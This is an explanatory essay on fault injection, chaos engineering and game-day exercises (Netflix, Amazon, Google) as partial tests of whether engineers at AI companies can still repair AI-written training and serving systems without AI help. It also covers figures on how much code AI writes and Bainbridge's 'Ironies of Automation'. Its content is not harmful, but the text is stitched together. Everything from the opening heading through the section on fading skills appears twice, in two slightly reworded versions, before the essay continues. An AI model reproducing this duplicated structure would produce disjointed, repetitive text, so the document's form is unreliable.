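# Fault injection and game-day exercises as partial tests of whether people can repair AI systems

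## What is a repair test, and why consider one for AI systems?

Fault injection means deliberately putting a defect or failure into a system to see what happens. Engineers use it to learn whether computers, aircraft electronics or power plants keep working when a part fails, and whether the people in charge can get them working again. In a repair test, organisers inject faults and score a person or team on finding and fixing them.

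Repair tests have become relevant to companies that build large AI models. AI now writes most of the code at one or more of these companies, and it is not clear that the engineers could still repair that code without AI. The most direct check would be to have them rebuild the system from scratch, which would be slow and very expensive. Repair tests cost far less, but it is harder to tell how much they show about the engineers' abilities.

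### The systems that would need repair

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that a program uses to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The *training stack* is the hardware, software and data pipelines that produce the model. The *serving stack* is the hardware and software that run the finished model for users.

Training begins with the data pipeline, which collects text, removes duplicates and junk, cuts the text into tokens and delivers them in shuffled batches. For each batch, the program compares the model's predictions with the real text and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. The optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the parameters. The simplest rule is θ ← θ − ηg, where θ is the parameters, g is the gradient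 and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Common optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients. A misplaced minus sign wrecks a run within minutes, but a learning rate that is somewhat too high may only make the final model a little worse, without an error message.

Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) would take a single chip far too long, so thousands of chips share the work. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, split among its chips, which pass intermediate results to one another. The groups process different parts of a batch and average their gradients. If one chip returns wrong numbers without crashing, the averaging spreads its error to every copy.

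Hardware at this scale fails often, so the program periodically saves a checkpoint containing the parameters, the optimizer's running averages and the current position in the data. A cluster scheduler assigns machines to jobs and can restart a crashed job from its last checkpoint.

On the serving side, a request router sends each user's question to a machine with spare capacity. There the inference engine runs the model to produce a score z_i for every token i that could come next. It then samples one token, with the probability of token i proportional to exp(z_i / T), where T is the temperature. The engine nearly always picks the top-scoring token when T is low and picks almost at random when T is very high. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Monitoring software records delays, errors and, in a well-run service, some measure of answer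 quality.

### The steps of a repair

Suppose an update to the serving software makes one machine in ten read a sampling temperature of 0.7 as 7. Nothing crashes, and every request gets a reply in the usual time, but about a tenth of the replies are incoherent. This is a *silent fault*, a defect that degrades results without an error message or a crash.

The first step is *detection*, when somebody notices the problem, perhaps because users complain or because a monitor that sends the same test questions every few minutes starts to get nonsense back. The engineer on duty may then tell the router to avoid the machines with the update, or may perform a *rollback*, a return to an earlier version known to work. Either action is a *mitigation*, which restores service whether or not anyone knows the cause. *Diagnosis* means finding the cause. Here an engineer could send the same question to a good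 machine and a bad one, see that the scores z agree while the chosen tokens differ, conclude that the fault is in sampling, and trace it to the line that reads the temperature. *Correction* is the change to that line. In *verification*, the engineer reruns the test questions on a corrected machine and checks that it reads its other settings properly before the router sends users back to it.

The steps need not come in this order. Engineers in an outage often roll back first and look for the cause later, or never. This is sensible for the users, but it makes understanding harder to measure, because a restored service is then weak evidence that the engineer knew what was wrong.

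*When AI builds itself*, an essay published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a real failure in a training stack. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tried one environment setting after another, isolated an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours and would normally take two to three days. The company offers the story as an example of what Claude can do, but the repair also gave a human very little practice, because Claude did the diagnosis and verification while the engineer mainly handed over the problem.

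### Terms for breaking things on purpose

A *planted fault* is a defect that testers introduce on purpose. *Chaos engineering* is fault injection run as an experiment, often on live systems, to check a stated expectation about how they behave, such as that users will notice nothing if one data centre goes offline. The best-known examples are Chaos Monkey, Netflix's program for switching off its own servers at random, and DiRT, Google's company-wide disaster exercises. A *game day* is a scheduled exercise in which a team responds to a planted or simulated failure. Many game days produce a list of things to improve but no scores. A *repair test* produces a score for finding and fixing planted faults, and it is *unassisted* if people work without help from AI models. Engineers could also lack that help in a real failure. In the temperature example, their own AI assistant might be running on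 the faulty machines.

A common score is *mean time to repair*, the average time from the start of a repair to restored function. Repairs of 20, 40 and 180 minutes give a mean of 80, which hides how much the team struggled with the third fault. The score also excludes the time before a repair starts, so if a silent fault spoils results for a month before anybody notices, that month isn't counted.

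In a *full rebuild*, people reconstruct a working training or serving system from scratch, without AI help. They have to supply every part themselves, including parts that no tester thought of breaking. The two exercises differ in *test coverage*, the share of possible losses of capability that a test would reveal. (In programming, the phrase means the share of a program's code that its automatic tests run.) Suppose a team has forgotten both how to restore a checkpoint and how to choose a learning rate for a new model. An exercise with a corrupted checkpoint would expose the first gap but might not expose the second. A rebuild would probably expose both.

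### How much of the code AI writes

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging into its codebase, according to *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its programming agent Claude Code in preview. The measure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic's records can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the records have gaps and the remaining lines include other machine-generated code.

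In a newer figure from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The daily volume of code per engineer over the preceding three months averaged more than 45 times the 2024 level. The prospectus does not define a "contribution" or state how much of the generated code reaches production without human editing, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out. No third party has verified these internal data. Some of the apparent rise from 80% to 90% may therefore come from a change in what Anthropic counts.

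Such figures call for some caution, because an earlier one was disputed. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. About seven months later, articles reported him as saying that this was already true at his company. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed that claim. The dispute was about 2025, though, and later figures make it hard to deny that AI's share is rising, even if the exact share is uncertain.

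Other companies have published less, and what they have published is older. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft's chief executive had put the share of code written by AI at about 30% in April 2025, that Salesforce had given a similar figure, and that a study in *Science* found AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions it examined from US users on GitHub. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, used to cite 25% and later more than 30%. He has since called the percentage meaningless, saying that AI now influences nearly every line, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. He prefers to cite the four weeks after Google introduced its coding agent Argon, when engineers submitted 30% more changes and rolled back about a third fewer.

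None of these percentages measures understanding. An engineer who specifies a change and reviews it line by line may know it as well as one who typed it. But Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code grows. One employee quoted in the essay says of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This single remark proves little about the rest of the staff, but it describes the condition that a repair test would look for.

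Anthropic's case for human understanding, even if Claude repairs things faster, is partly about safety. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company, in an amended version of the prospectus, says it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build successive frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. A company that relies on its staff's understanding needs a way to check that they still have it.

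### Why unused skills might fade

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes the classic argument that automation weakens the skills and knowledge of the people who must step in when it fails. The paper is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over in abnormal conditions. Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. Diagnosis requires knowledge of how the process behaves, and people find that knowledge harder to recall when they seldom need it. They develop it only by acting and seeing the result, so classroom instruction is a poor substitute.

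The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Taking over also demands more skill than ordinary operation did, because it happens when something has gone wrong.

Two more of Bainbridge's points apply closely to AI companies. She wrote that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Anthropic's senior engineers learned to program before Claude could. Since the start of 2025, the share of junior people in its technical departments has fallen from 21% to 14%, and among new technical hires from 27% to 9%, according to the Russian business outlet Инк, summarising a company report. Fewer people are thus entering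 at the level where engineers have traditionally learned by fixing small things, and those who do enter have Claude's help from the first day. Bainbridge also wrote that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the largest investment in training. If Google's rollbacks really have dropped by a third, its engineers have had a third fewer chances to practise fixing mistakes.

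The analogy has limits. A chemical process keeps moving while the operator thinks, whereas engineers can usually stop a training job, copy it and go back to a checkpoint. Reviewing code is also more active than watching a dial. Bainbridge supported her argument with studies from industry and did not measure programmers, so we need experiments on programmers to learn whether AI assistance erodes their skills. Still, I think her paper establishes fairly securely that nobody should infer present skill from past skill.

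## What is a repair test, and why consider one for AI systems?

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a defect or failure into a system to see what happens. Engineers use it to learn whether computers, aircraft electronics or power plants keep working when a part fails, and whether the people in charge can get them working again. In a repair test, organisers inject faults and score a person or team on finding and fixing them.

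Repair tests have become relevant to companies that build large AI models because at least one of them now uses AI to write most of its code, and it is not obvious that its engineers could still repair that code without AI. The most direct check would be to have them rebuild the system from scratch, which would be slow and very expensive. Repair tests cost far less, but it is harder to say how much they show.

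### The systems that would need repair

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that a program uses to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The *training stack* is the hardware, software and data pipelines that produce the model. The *serving stack* is the hardware and software that run the finished model for its users.

Training begins with the data pipeline, which collects text, removes duplicates and junk, splits the text into tokens and delivers them in shuffled batches. For each batch, the program compares the model's predictions with the real text and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. The optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the parameters. The simplest rule is θ ← θ − ηg, where θ is the parameters,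 g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Common optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients. A misplaced minus sign ruins a run almost immediately, but a learning rate that is somewhat too high may only make the final model slightly worse, without an error message.

One chip would take too long to do this work for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), so thousands of chips share it. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, split among the chips, which pass intermediate results to one another. The groups process different parts of a batch and average their gradients. If one chip returns wrong numbers without crashing, the averaging spreads its error to every copy.

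Hardware at this scale fails often, so the program periodically saves a checkpoint containing the parameters, the optimizer's running averages and the current position in the data. A cluster scheduler assigns machines to jobs and can restart a crashed job from its last checkpoint.

On the serving side, a request router sends each user's question to a machine with spare capacity, where the inference engine runs the model to score every token that could come next. The engine then samples a token, choosing token i with probability proportional to exp(z_i / T), where z_i is the token's score and T is the temperature. At a low T it nearly always picks the top-scoring token, and at a very high T it picks almost at random. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Monitoring software records delays, errors and, in a well-run service, some measure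 of answer quality.

### The steps of a repair

Suppose an update to the serving software makes one machine in ten read a temperature of 0.7 as 7. Every request still gets a reply, but about a tenth of the replies are incoherent. This is a *silent fault*, a defect that degrades results without an error message or a crash.

Repair starts with *detection*, when somebody notices the problem, perhaps because users complain or because a monitor that sends the same test questions every few minutes starts to get nonsense back. The engineer on duty may then set the router to avoid the machines with the update, or may perform a *rollback*, a return to an earlier version that worked. Either action is a *mitigation*, which restores service whether or not anyone knows the cause. *Diagnosis* means finding the cause. Here an engineer could send the same question to a good machine and a bad one, see that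 the scores z agree while the probabilities differ, conclude that the fault is in sampling, and trace it to the line that reads the temperature. *Correction* means changing that line. For *verification*, the engineer reruns the test questions on a corrected machine and checks that it reads its other settings properly before the router sends users back to it.

The steps need not come in this order. Engineers in an outage often roll back first and look for the cause later, or never. That is sensible for users, but it means a restored service is weak evidence that the person who restored it understood what was wrong.

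*When AI builds itself*, an essay Anthropic published in June 2026, describes a real failure in a training stack. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a little text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tried one environment setting after another, isolated an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours and would normally take two to three days. The company offers the story as an example of what Claude can do, but it is also an example of a repair in which the model did the diagnosis and the engineer got very little practice.

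### Terms for breaking things on purpose

A *planted fault* is a defect that testers introduce on purpose. *Chaos engineering* is fault injection run as an experiment, often on live systems, to check a stated expectation about how they behave, for instance that users will notice nothing if one data centre goes offline. The best-known examples of deliberate breakage are Chaos Monkey, Netflix's program for switching off its own servers at random, and DiRT, Google's company-wide disaster exercises. A *game day* is a scheduled exercise in which a team responds to a planted or simulated failure. It may produce only a list of things to improve, whereas a *repair test* produces a score for finding and fixing planted faults. An exercise is *unassisted* if people work without help from AI models. They might have to do so in a real failure, since in the temperature example the engineers' own AI assistant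 might be running on the faulty machines.

A common score is *mean time to repair*, the average time from the start of a repair to restored function. Repairs of 20, 40 and 180 minutes have a mean of 80 minutes, which hides how much the team struggled with the third fault. The score also excludes the time before a repair starts, so if a fault spoils results for a month before anybody notices, that month isn't counted.

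In a *full rebuild*, people reconstruct a working training or serving system from scratch, without AI help. They have to supply every part themselves, including parts that no tester thought of breaking. A rebuild should therefore have higher *test coverage* than a repair test, meaning that it would reveal a larger share of possible losses of capability. (Programmers use the same phrase for the share of a program's code that its automatic tests run.) If a team had forgotten both how to restore a checkpoint and how to choose a learning rate for a new model, a test with a corrupted checkpoint would reveal only the first gap, while a rebuild would probably reveal both.

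### How much of the code AI writes

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The measure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic's records can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the records have gaps and the remaining lines also include machine-generated code.

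The prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing gives a newer figure. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, and the daily volume of code per engineer from July to September averaged more than 45 times the 2024 level. The prospectus does not define a "contribution", so some of the apparent rise from 80% to 90% may come from a change in what Anthropic counts. It also leaves open how much of the generated code reaches production without human edits, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out. No third party has verified these internal data.

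Figures for how much code AI writes call for caution, because an earlier one was disputed. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, various articles reported him saying that this was already true at his company. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed that claim. The dispute concerned 2025, and later figures make it hard to deny that AI's share is growing, even if the exact share is uncertain.

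The figures from other companies are mostly older. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft's chief executive had put AI's share of code at about 30% in April 2025, that Salesforce had given a similar figure, and that a study in *Science* found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions it examined from the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, used to cite 25% and later more than 30%. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that he no longer considers the percentage meaningful because AI influences nearly every line. He prefers to cite the four weeks after Google introduced its coding agent Argon, when engineers submitted 30% more changes and rolled back about a third fewer.

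None of these percentages measures how well engineers understand the code. An engineer who specifies a change and reviews it line by line may know it as well as one who typed it. But review takes time, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code grows. The essay quotes one employee on days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". One remark proves little about the rest of the staff, but it describes the lack of understanding that a repair test would be designed to detect.

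Even if Claude repairs things faster than people do, Anthropic has a safety reason for wanting people to understand its systems. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that, in an amended prospectus, the company says it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build successive frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. A company that relies on its staff's understanding needs a way to check that they still have it.

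### Why unused skills might fade

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes the classic argument that automation weakens the people who must step in when it fails. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over in abnormal conditions. Operators need manual skill to take over and knowledge of how the process behaves to diagnose what is wrong. Manual skill deteriorates without use, and knowledge becomes harder to retrieve when people seldom need it. Classroom instruction is a poor substitute for practice because people develop this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result.

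The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who must act at once on an alarm does not have that time. Taking over also demands more skill than ordinary operation did, because it happens when something has gone wrong. Bainbridge thinks computer advice does not solve the problem, because an operator who follows instructions gets no practice in thinking.

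She also worried that former manual operators were running the automated plants of her day with skills that later generations would have no chance to acquire. Something similar may be happening at Anthropic. Since the start of 2025, the share of junior people in its technical departments has fallen from 21% to 14%, and their share of new technical hires from 27% to 9%, according to the Russian business outlet Инк's summary of a report by the company. A smaller share of new hires is therefore starting at the level where engineers have traditionally learned by fixing small things.

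Greater reliability makes the problem worse because the automation that least often needs a human may require the largest investment in training. If Google's engineers do roll back a third fewer changes, they get less practice at fixing mistakes.

The analogy has limits. A chemical process keeps running while the operator thinks, whereas engineers can usually stop a training job, copy it and go back to a checkpoint. Reviewing code is also more active than watching a dial. Bainbridge supported her argument with studies from industry, so finding out whether AI assistance erodes programmers' skills would take experiments on programmers. Her paper still gives good reason not to assume that people who once had a skill have kept it.

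She recommended practice, either through a short period of hands-on control each shift or on a simulator. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault. A trainer can only present rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not, and hope to teach general strategies. A planted fault is such an event, so a repair test has the same limitation.

### What a full rebuild would cost

The research institute Epoch AI estimates the cost of a training run by adding the cost of energy to the depreciation of the chips, servers and network during the run. In an early application of this method to 45 frontier models, costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data to July 2026 in 2023 dollars. The most expensive run on the chart cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, though the estimates are substantially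 uncertain.

These sums cover only the final run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. Much of the rest paid for experiments to find out what works. Engineers rebuilding a model could skip most of those experiments if they still knew what works, but would have to pay to repeat some if they had lost that knowledge. The price of a rebuild therefore depends on the knowledge that the rebuild is meant to test.

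A large laboratory could still afford a full rebuild. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a $500 million run would cost about 5% of that. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports the company as saying that customers want more computing than it has, and a rebuild would tie up chips and senior engineers to produce a model no better than the existing one. It is hard to imagine any company doing this often. A small rebuild, in which people write a new training stack and train a modest model on it, would be much cheaper, but it would miss the failures that appear only when thousands of chips work together.

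Planting a fault takes a copy of some part of the system, a person who knows how to break it convincingly, and a few hours of an engineer's time. A company could repeat the exercise every month with different people. Whether it should rely on the results depends on how much success on planted faults shows about people's ability to repair an AI system unassisted after a failure nobody planned. It also depends on what those people could have forgotten, about why the system works or how to rebuild it, and still pass.

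## How do Chaos Monkey, DiRT and game days work, and what do they test in people?

Software companies have deliberately broken their own live services since the early 2000s, and those services closely resemble the systems an AI company uses to serve its models. Most of the exercises began as tests of machines. At Netflix, engineers are mainly there to step in if something goes wrong. Amazon and Google made the responders part of the test, and Google also runs training exercises that focus mostly on what its engineers know.

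### Netflix's experiments

Netflix runs much of its service on virtual machines that it rents from Amazon. Chaos Monkey picks some of these machines at random and shuts them down while they are serving customers. It runs only in business hours, so that engineers are available if a service fails. In July 2011, Netflix compared this to preparing for a puncture on the motorway at night by poking a hole in a tyre at home every Sunday and practising the change.

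The comparison is slightly misleading. A weekly puncture would train the driver, whereas Netflix wanted its engineers to learn from each failure and build automatic recovery, so that nobody would notice the next time an instance died at three on a Sunday morning. They largely succeeded. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, report that all Netflix engineers had come to routinely design their services to survive the loss of an instance. Hochstein (2018), in *What I have learned doing chaos at Netfix*, recalls that Chaos Monkey had already exposed these weaknesses before he arrived. A sister program that slowed network traffic was too dangerous to use.

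Chaos Monkey therefore mainly changed how engineers designed services, and its success left them with less to repair. If it shuts down a hundred instances in a week without incident, Netflix has good evidence that its services have spare capacity and recover automatically, but no evidence that the engineers standing by could have fixed a failure.

Netflix later turned this kind of breakage into controlled experiments. Its Failure Injection Testing makes requests between internal services fail, and engineers can limit the failures to chosen users. Basiri and colleagues illustrate the method with the bookmark service, which stores where a viewer stopped watching. If bookmarks fail, the film should start from the beginning. To check this, engineers select a small percentage of users and divide them into two groups. They make all bookmark requests from the experimental group fail, let those from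 the control group through, and compare how many streams per second each group starts.

Suppose the groups are the same size and the control group starts 200 streams a second. If the experimental group starts 199, the fallback probably works. If it starts 150, about a quarter of attempts are failing and the engineers have found a weakness. The experiment is well designed, with a stated expectation and a control group, but its result doesn't depend on anyone's skill at repair.

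In Chaos Kong, Netflix rehearses losing one of the three geographic regions where it runs these services. Netflix cannot switch off an Amazon region, so its engineers act as though one had gone offline. They redirect that region's users to the other two and check that the number of streams started hardly changes. In 2017 they did this once a month. People do have to act in this exercise, but perhaps only a few of them. Kosewski's *Chaos Kong Endowing Netflix with Antifragility* describes a traffic engineer running the move between regions. That engineer practises mitigation but not diagnosis, because everyone involved already knows what is supposed to have failed.

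Netflix's engineers change their system hundreds of times a day, so Basiri and colleagues argue that confidence in an old experiment's results declines and that experiments should eventually run automatically. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a platform that generates and runs the experiments. Confidence in people presumably declines too, as they forget things or leave, but an automatic experiment doesn't restore it.

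### GameDay at Amazon

Jesse Robbins drew on his training as a firefighter when he designed GameDay at Amazon in the early 2000s. His official title was Master of Disaster, according to Everything Sysadmin's *DevOps* (2012).

Robbins began by telling the whole company in briefings to expect a disaster of a certain size, such as the destruction of a data centre. Teams usually had a few months to remove any single component whose failure would stop their service. They did not know which data centre would go down or exactly when. On the day, the organisers cut the power to a real facility. Engineers received an alert through the normal incident system, perhaps about servers that had stopped responding, and followed their procedures. For one exercise, Robbins wrote a minute-by-minute script of a fire, and the organisers posed as facilities workers and phoned the operations staff with updates.

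GameDay tested both machines and people. The months of warning gave designers time to strengthen their systems, and the surprise on the day tested the responders. Real power cuts also caused unscripted problems. Sometimes they took down a monitoring system that engineers needed for the recovery. Robbins called such problems latent defects, because they show up only when something else fails. They test people well because responders have to diagnose a fault that even the organisers did not expect. But they are hard to score, because two teams in the same exercise may face problems of very different difficulty.

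Robbins claimed that game days benefit people as well as machines. The benefits USENIX lists include greater confidence and competence in responding to failure under stress. This is plausible, but a company cannot easily confirm it from its own game days. If recovery is faster the second time, the engineers may have become more skilled, or they may have repaired the systems that slowed them down the first time.

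### How Google runs DiRT

Google's site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep its services running, founded the company's Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) in 2006 and began with role-playing exercises, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. DiRT grew into an annual company-wide exercise, and *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account from inside Google, explains how it works.

Individual teams write tests for their own services. A technical team reviews every test for quality and likely damage, and designs the largest outages itself. Each test must have a plan for undoing it. The organisers may first run an untried test in an isolated copy of the system, although such copies often differ from the live system, which makes the results less realistic. Coordinators schedule the tests so that they do not interfere with one another.

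Staff learn the week or month of a DiRT exercise three or four months ahead. The exercise runs day and night for 72 to 96 hours. Kripa Krishnan, who took charge of DiRT a year after it began, has described tests that power down a data centre, corrupt stored data or put an entire team out of contact for 72 hours so that other teams have to manage without it. Some engineers respond while others act as proctors and follow the responders' messages. By the third day the responders are tired, and the organisers want to see how they cope, because in a real emergency there may be nobody to take over at the end of a shift. Participants file a bug report on everything they find broken, including procedures, and one exercise can produce about a thousand reports.

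Google keeps critical staff, experts in the relevant area and leaders from taking part in DiRT exercises. Otherwise a team could pass because one person knew the answer, and Google would learn little about how the team would manage without that person. This is probably DiRT's most useful rule for a company that relies on AI. If engineers consult an AI model about every failure, they depend on it much as they would on an indispensable expert, and the organisers of a drill could exclude it for the same reason.

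Owners who know that their service would fail a test can declare it failed in advance and have it exempted, because breaking it would cause an outage without teaching them anything about the machine. Confidence that a service would survive does not exempt it. By 2013 hardly any applications needed an exemption, Krishnan said in *Google Vs. Zombies* (Claburn, 2013). The exemptions make sense for machines but less sense for people, because staff get no practice at recovering the services most likely to fail.

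During the exercise, experts in a command center monitor all the tests and can revert any that go wrong. According to *Building resilient systems to weather the unexpected* (Treynor, 2020), Google uses computing capacity that it does not need at that moment. If the engineers cannot find the fix quickly, Google stops the test before it needs the capacity again.

These precautions protect users, but they would distort a score. Suppose a team repairs two faults in 20 and 40 minutes, and the command center stops a third test after 120 minutes. The mean of the completed repairs is 30 minutes, but the mean for all three faults would be more than (20 + 40 + 120)/3 = 60 minutes, because the team had not repaired the third when the test stopped. A company that left out the stopped tests would overrate its engineers most when the faults were hardest. This matters little to Google as long as it uses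 DiRT to find things to fix, but a repair test would have to count the stopped tests.

### What happened in the exercises

Google gradually increased the scale of its disaster exercises. In the first, the overall disaster was only theoretical, and teams tested failures of their own services. In a later one, the organisers took down the main servers that held the company's source code, and found several critical functions that depended on them and had no backup. They then simulated an earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area by taking down a data centre that housed internal systems.

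Some teams tried to keep their services running by moving them to their office workstations. The offices were in Mountain View, near the imaginary earthquake, so the organisers disconnected that campus too. The data-centre outage also broke the login systems in ways that many people had not expected, and locked most teams out of their workstations. Unable to work, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the company's cafes.

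Teams in other parts of the world had the expertise to take over, but the alerts first had to be redirected to them, and the system for doing that had also failed. Another system, which tracked approvals for internal business, moved to a new location without trouble, so it would have passed a test of the machines alone. But it was useless there because all the critical approvers were in Mountain View, and only they could name replacements.

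Google had a written plan for emergency communications, but in the first DiRT exercise only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next drill more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40 callers. On another call, someone put the line on hold, and the others had to listen to the hold music because they couldn't remove the caller. These results show that a written procedure doesn't guarantee people can use it, and that one repetition can make a large difference when the missing knowledge is as simple as where to find a document. They are hard to read as a measure of individual ability.

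During a simulated long power cut, a Google data centre had to run on its backup generators. The staff needed to buy a large amount of diesel but could not reach the headquarters officials who would normally approve the purchase. They did not know where to find Google's procedure for emergency spending, so they turned to a colleague who was willing to pay the whole six-figure bill with his own card. They had found a way to keep the generators running, but not by the procedure the organisers expected them to use. Similarly, restoring a service does not show that a team has the knowledge under test if the team could have restored it without that knowledge.

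Perhaps the best DiRT example of diagnosis involved a fault that nobody planned. Google turned off a data centre and found that many of its machines would not come back, even when engineers cut and restored their power. The engineers took a night and a day to discover that the network had run out of the temporary addresses it lends to machines when they start. The planned power cut took no skill to identify; the difficulty came from restarting everything together, which almost nobody has reason to do in ordinary operation.

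In *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues distinguish resilience testing, which checks that a service survives a fault, from recovery testing, which checks that it can return to normal after a complete shutdown. Recovery testing demands more of people. They also want engineers to practise emergency measures in advance, partly to verify that "you know how to do them". In 2016 Google tried to end a YouTube outage with a risky load-shedding procedure, which set off a chain of further failures.

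DiRT has also included faults that hardly anyone could identify from an alert. Krishnan told Claburn that her team sometimes has corrupt data introduced into a system to see how long people take to find the problem. This is close to a repair test with a silent fault. Time to detection would be an obvious way to score it, but the interview gives no times.

In another attempt, the organisers simulated the loss of network packets at a time of day with almost no traffic, and nobody noticed. Krishnan said they would have had to cause a full outage for anyone to see an effect. The lack of any visible effect counts as resilience in a test of machines, but it doesn't show whether people can detect a fault, because there may have been nothing for them to detect. The organisers of a repair test therefore need separate evidence that a planted fault degraded the service.

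Google learned from Hurricane Sandy in 2012 that its scenarios had neglected employees' lives outside work. Its technical systems held up well, but staff were dealing with flooded homes and power cuts and could not find the colleagues they needed, and their questions overwhelmed incident managers. The next DiRT exercise bombarded incident managers with similar messages, such as requests to pay for expensive flights home. Krishnan was surprised that the participants organised themselves and coped well, although the exercise simulated a problem Google already knew about.

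The exercises occupied hundreds of engineers and operations staff for several days and disrupted other work. DiRT also caused accidental outages and sometimes cost Google revenue. Google still considered the exercises worthwhile, partly because everyone needed to contain an accident was already on hand. An AI laboratory could avoid some of the risk by breaking an isolated copy of its serving stack, but it would then be less likely to discover problems like the missing network addresses.

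As Google fixes the problems DiRT finds, it learns less about people from repeating old tests. Some tests that were once too dangerous to run are now automatic and "considered uninteresting", according to O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*. The systems have improved, but engineers no longer practise those recoveries, much as Netflix's engineers stopped practising the loss of an instance.

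### Google's training exercises

Google's training for new SREs focuses more on what people understand. The engineers take turns being on call, when they receive the alerts and must respond to them. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes several ways to prepare them.

*Wheel of Misfortune* is a role-playing game that some teams play every week. A game master chooses two engineers and announces an alert. The engineers say what they would look at or do, and the game master tells them what they would see. They try to find the cause in 30 to 60 minutes while their colleagues watch. The scenario may be an old outage that newer staff missed or an imagined failure in a feature that has not yet launched.

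No real system is running during the game, so it tests only people. It takes few resources and lets colleagues hear how someone reasons, which a repair time does not show. But the imaginary system behaves only as the game master thinks the real one would. The game master may also steer players away from false leads, which helps them learn but would spoil a test. An engineer who can name the right command may also be unable to use it correctly at four in the morning.

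In *Break Real Things, Fix Real Things*, a team takes one copy of its system out of live use, or borrows a smaller version kept for testing. Software sends it artificial requests that resemble those of real users. Experienced engineers then introduce faults, such as a wrong setting, a memory leak or a storage bottleneck. New engineers use the company's ordinary monitoring tools to find out what has changed, work out what contributed to it and repair the system. The podcast *You (and AI) can't automate reliability away* reports that Google also has a course named Simulating Production Breakages, in which trainees troubleshoot a real system built for the purpose.

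These exercises come closest to a repair test as defined here, because everyone could face the same fault and a slow repair would not harm customers. Organisers would only need to add a score and a rule about AI assistance. As with Bainbridge's simulators, trainers can present only faults they know about, so a trainee can do well by learning which faults experienced colleagues tend to choose.

The Google Search reliability team runs a quarterly exercise called *Let's burn a search cluster to the ground!* It does not necessarily require anyone to repair anything. Participants first discuss which measurements might change as they damage the system, then predict what will happen and why. Next, they impair the system step by step and compare the results with their predictions. The exercise also reveals new bugs, because the systems do not always degrade as gracefully as the team expects.

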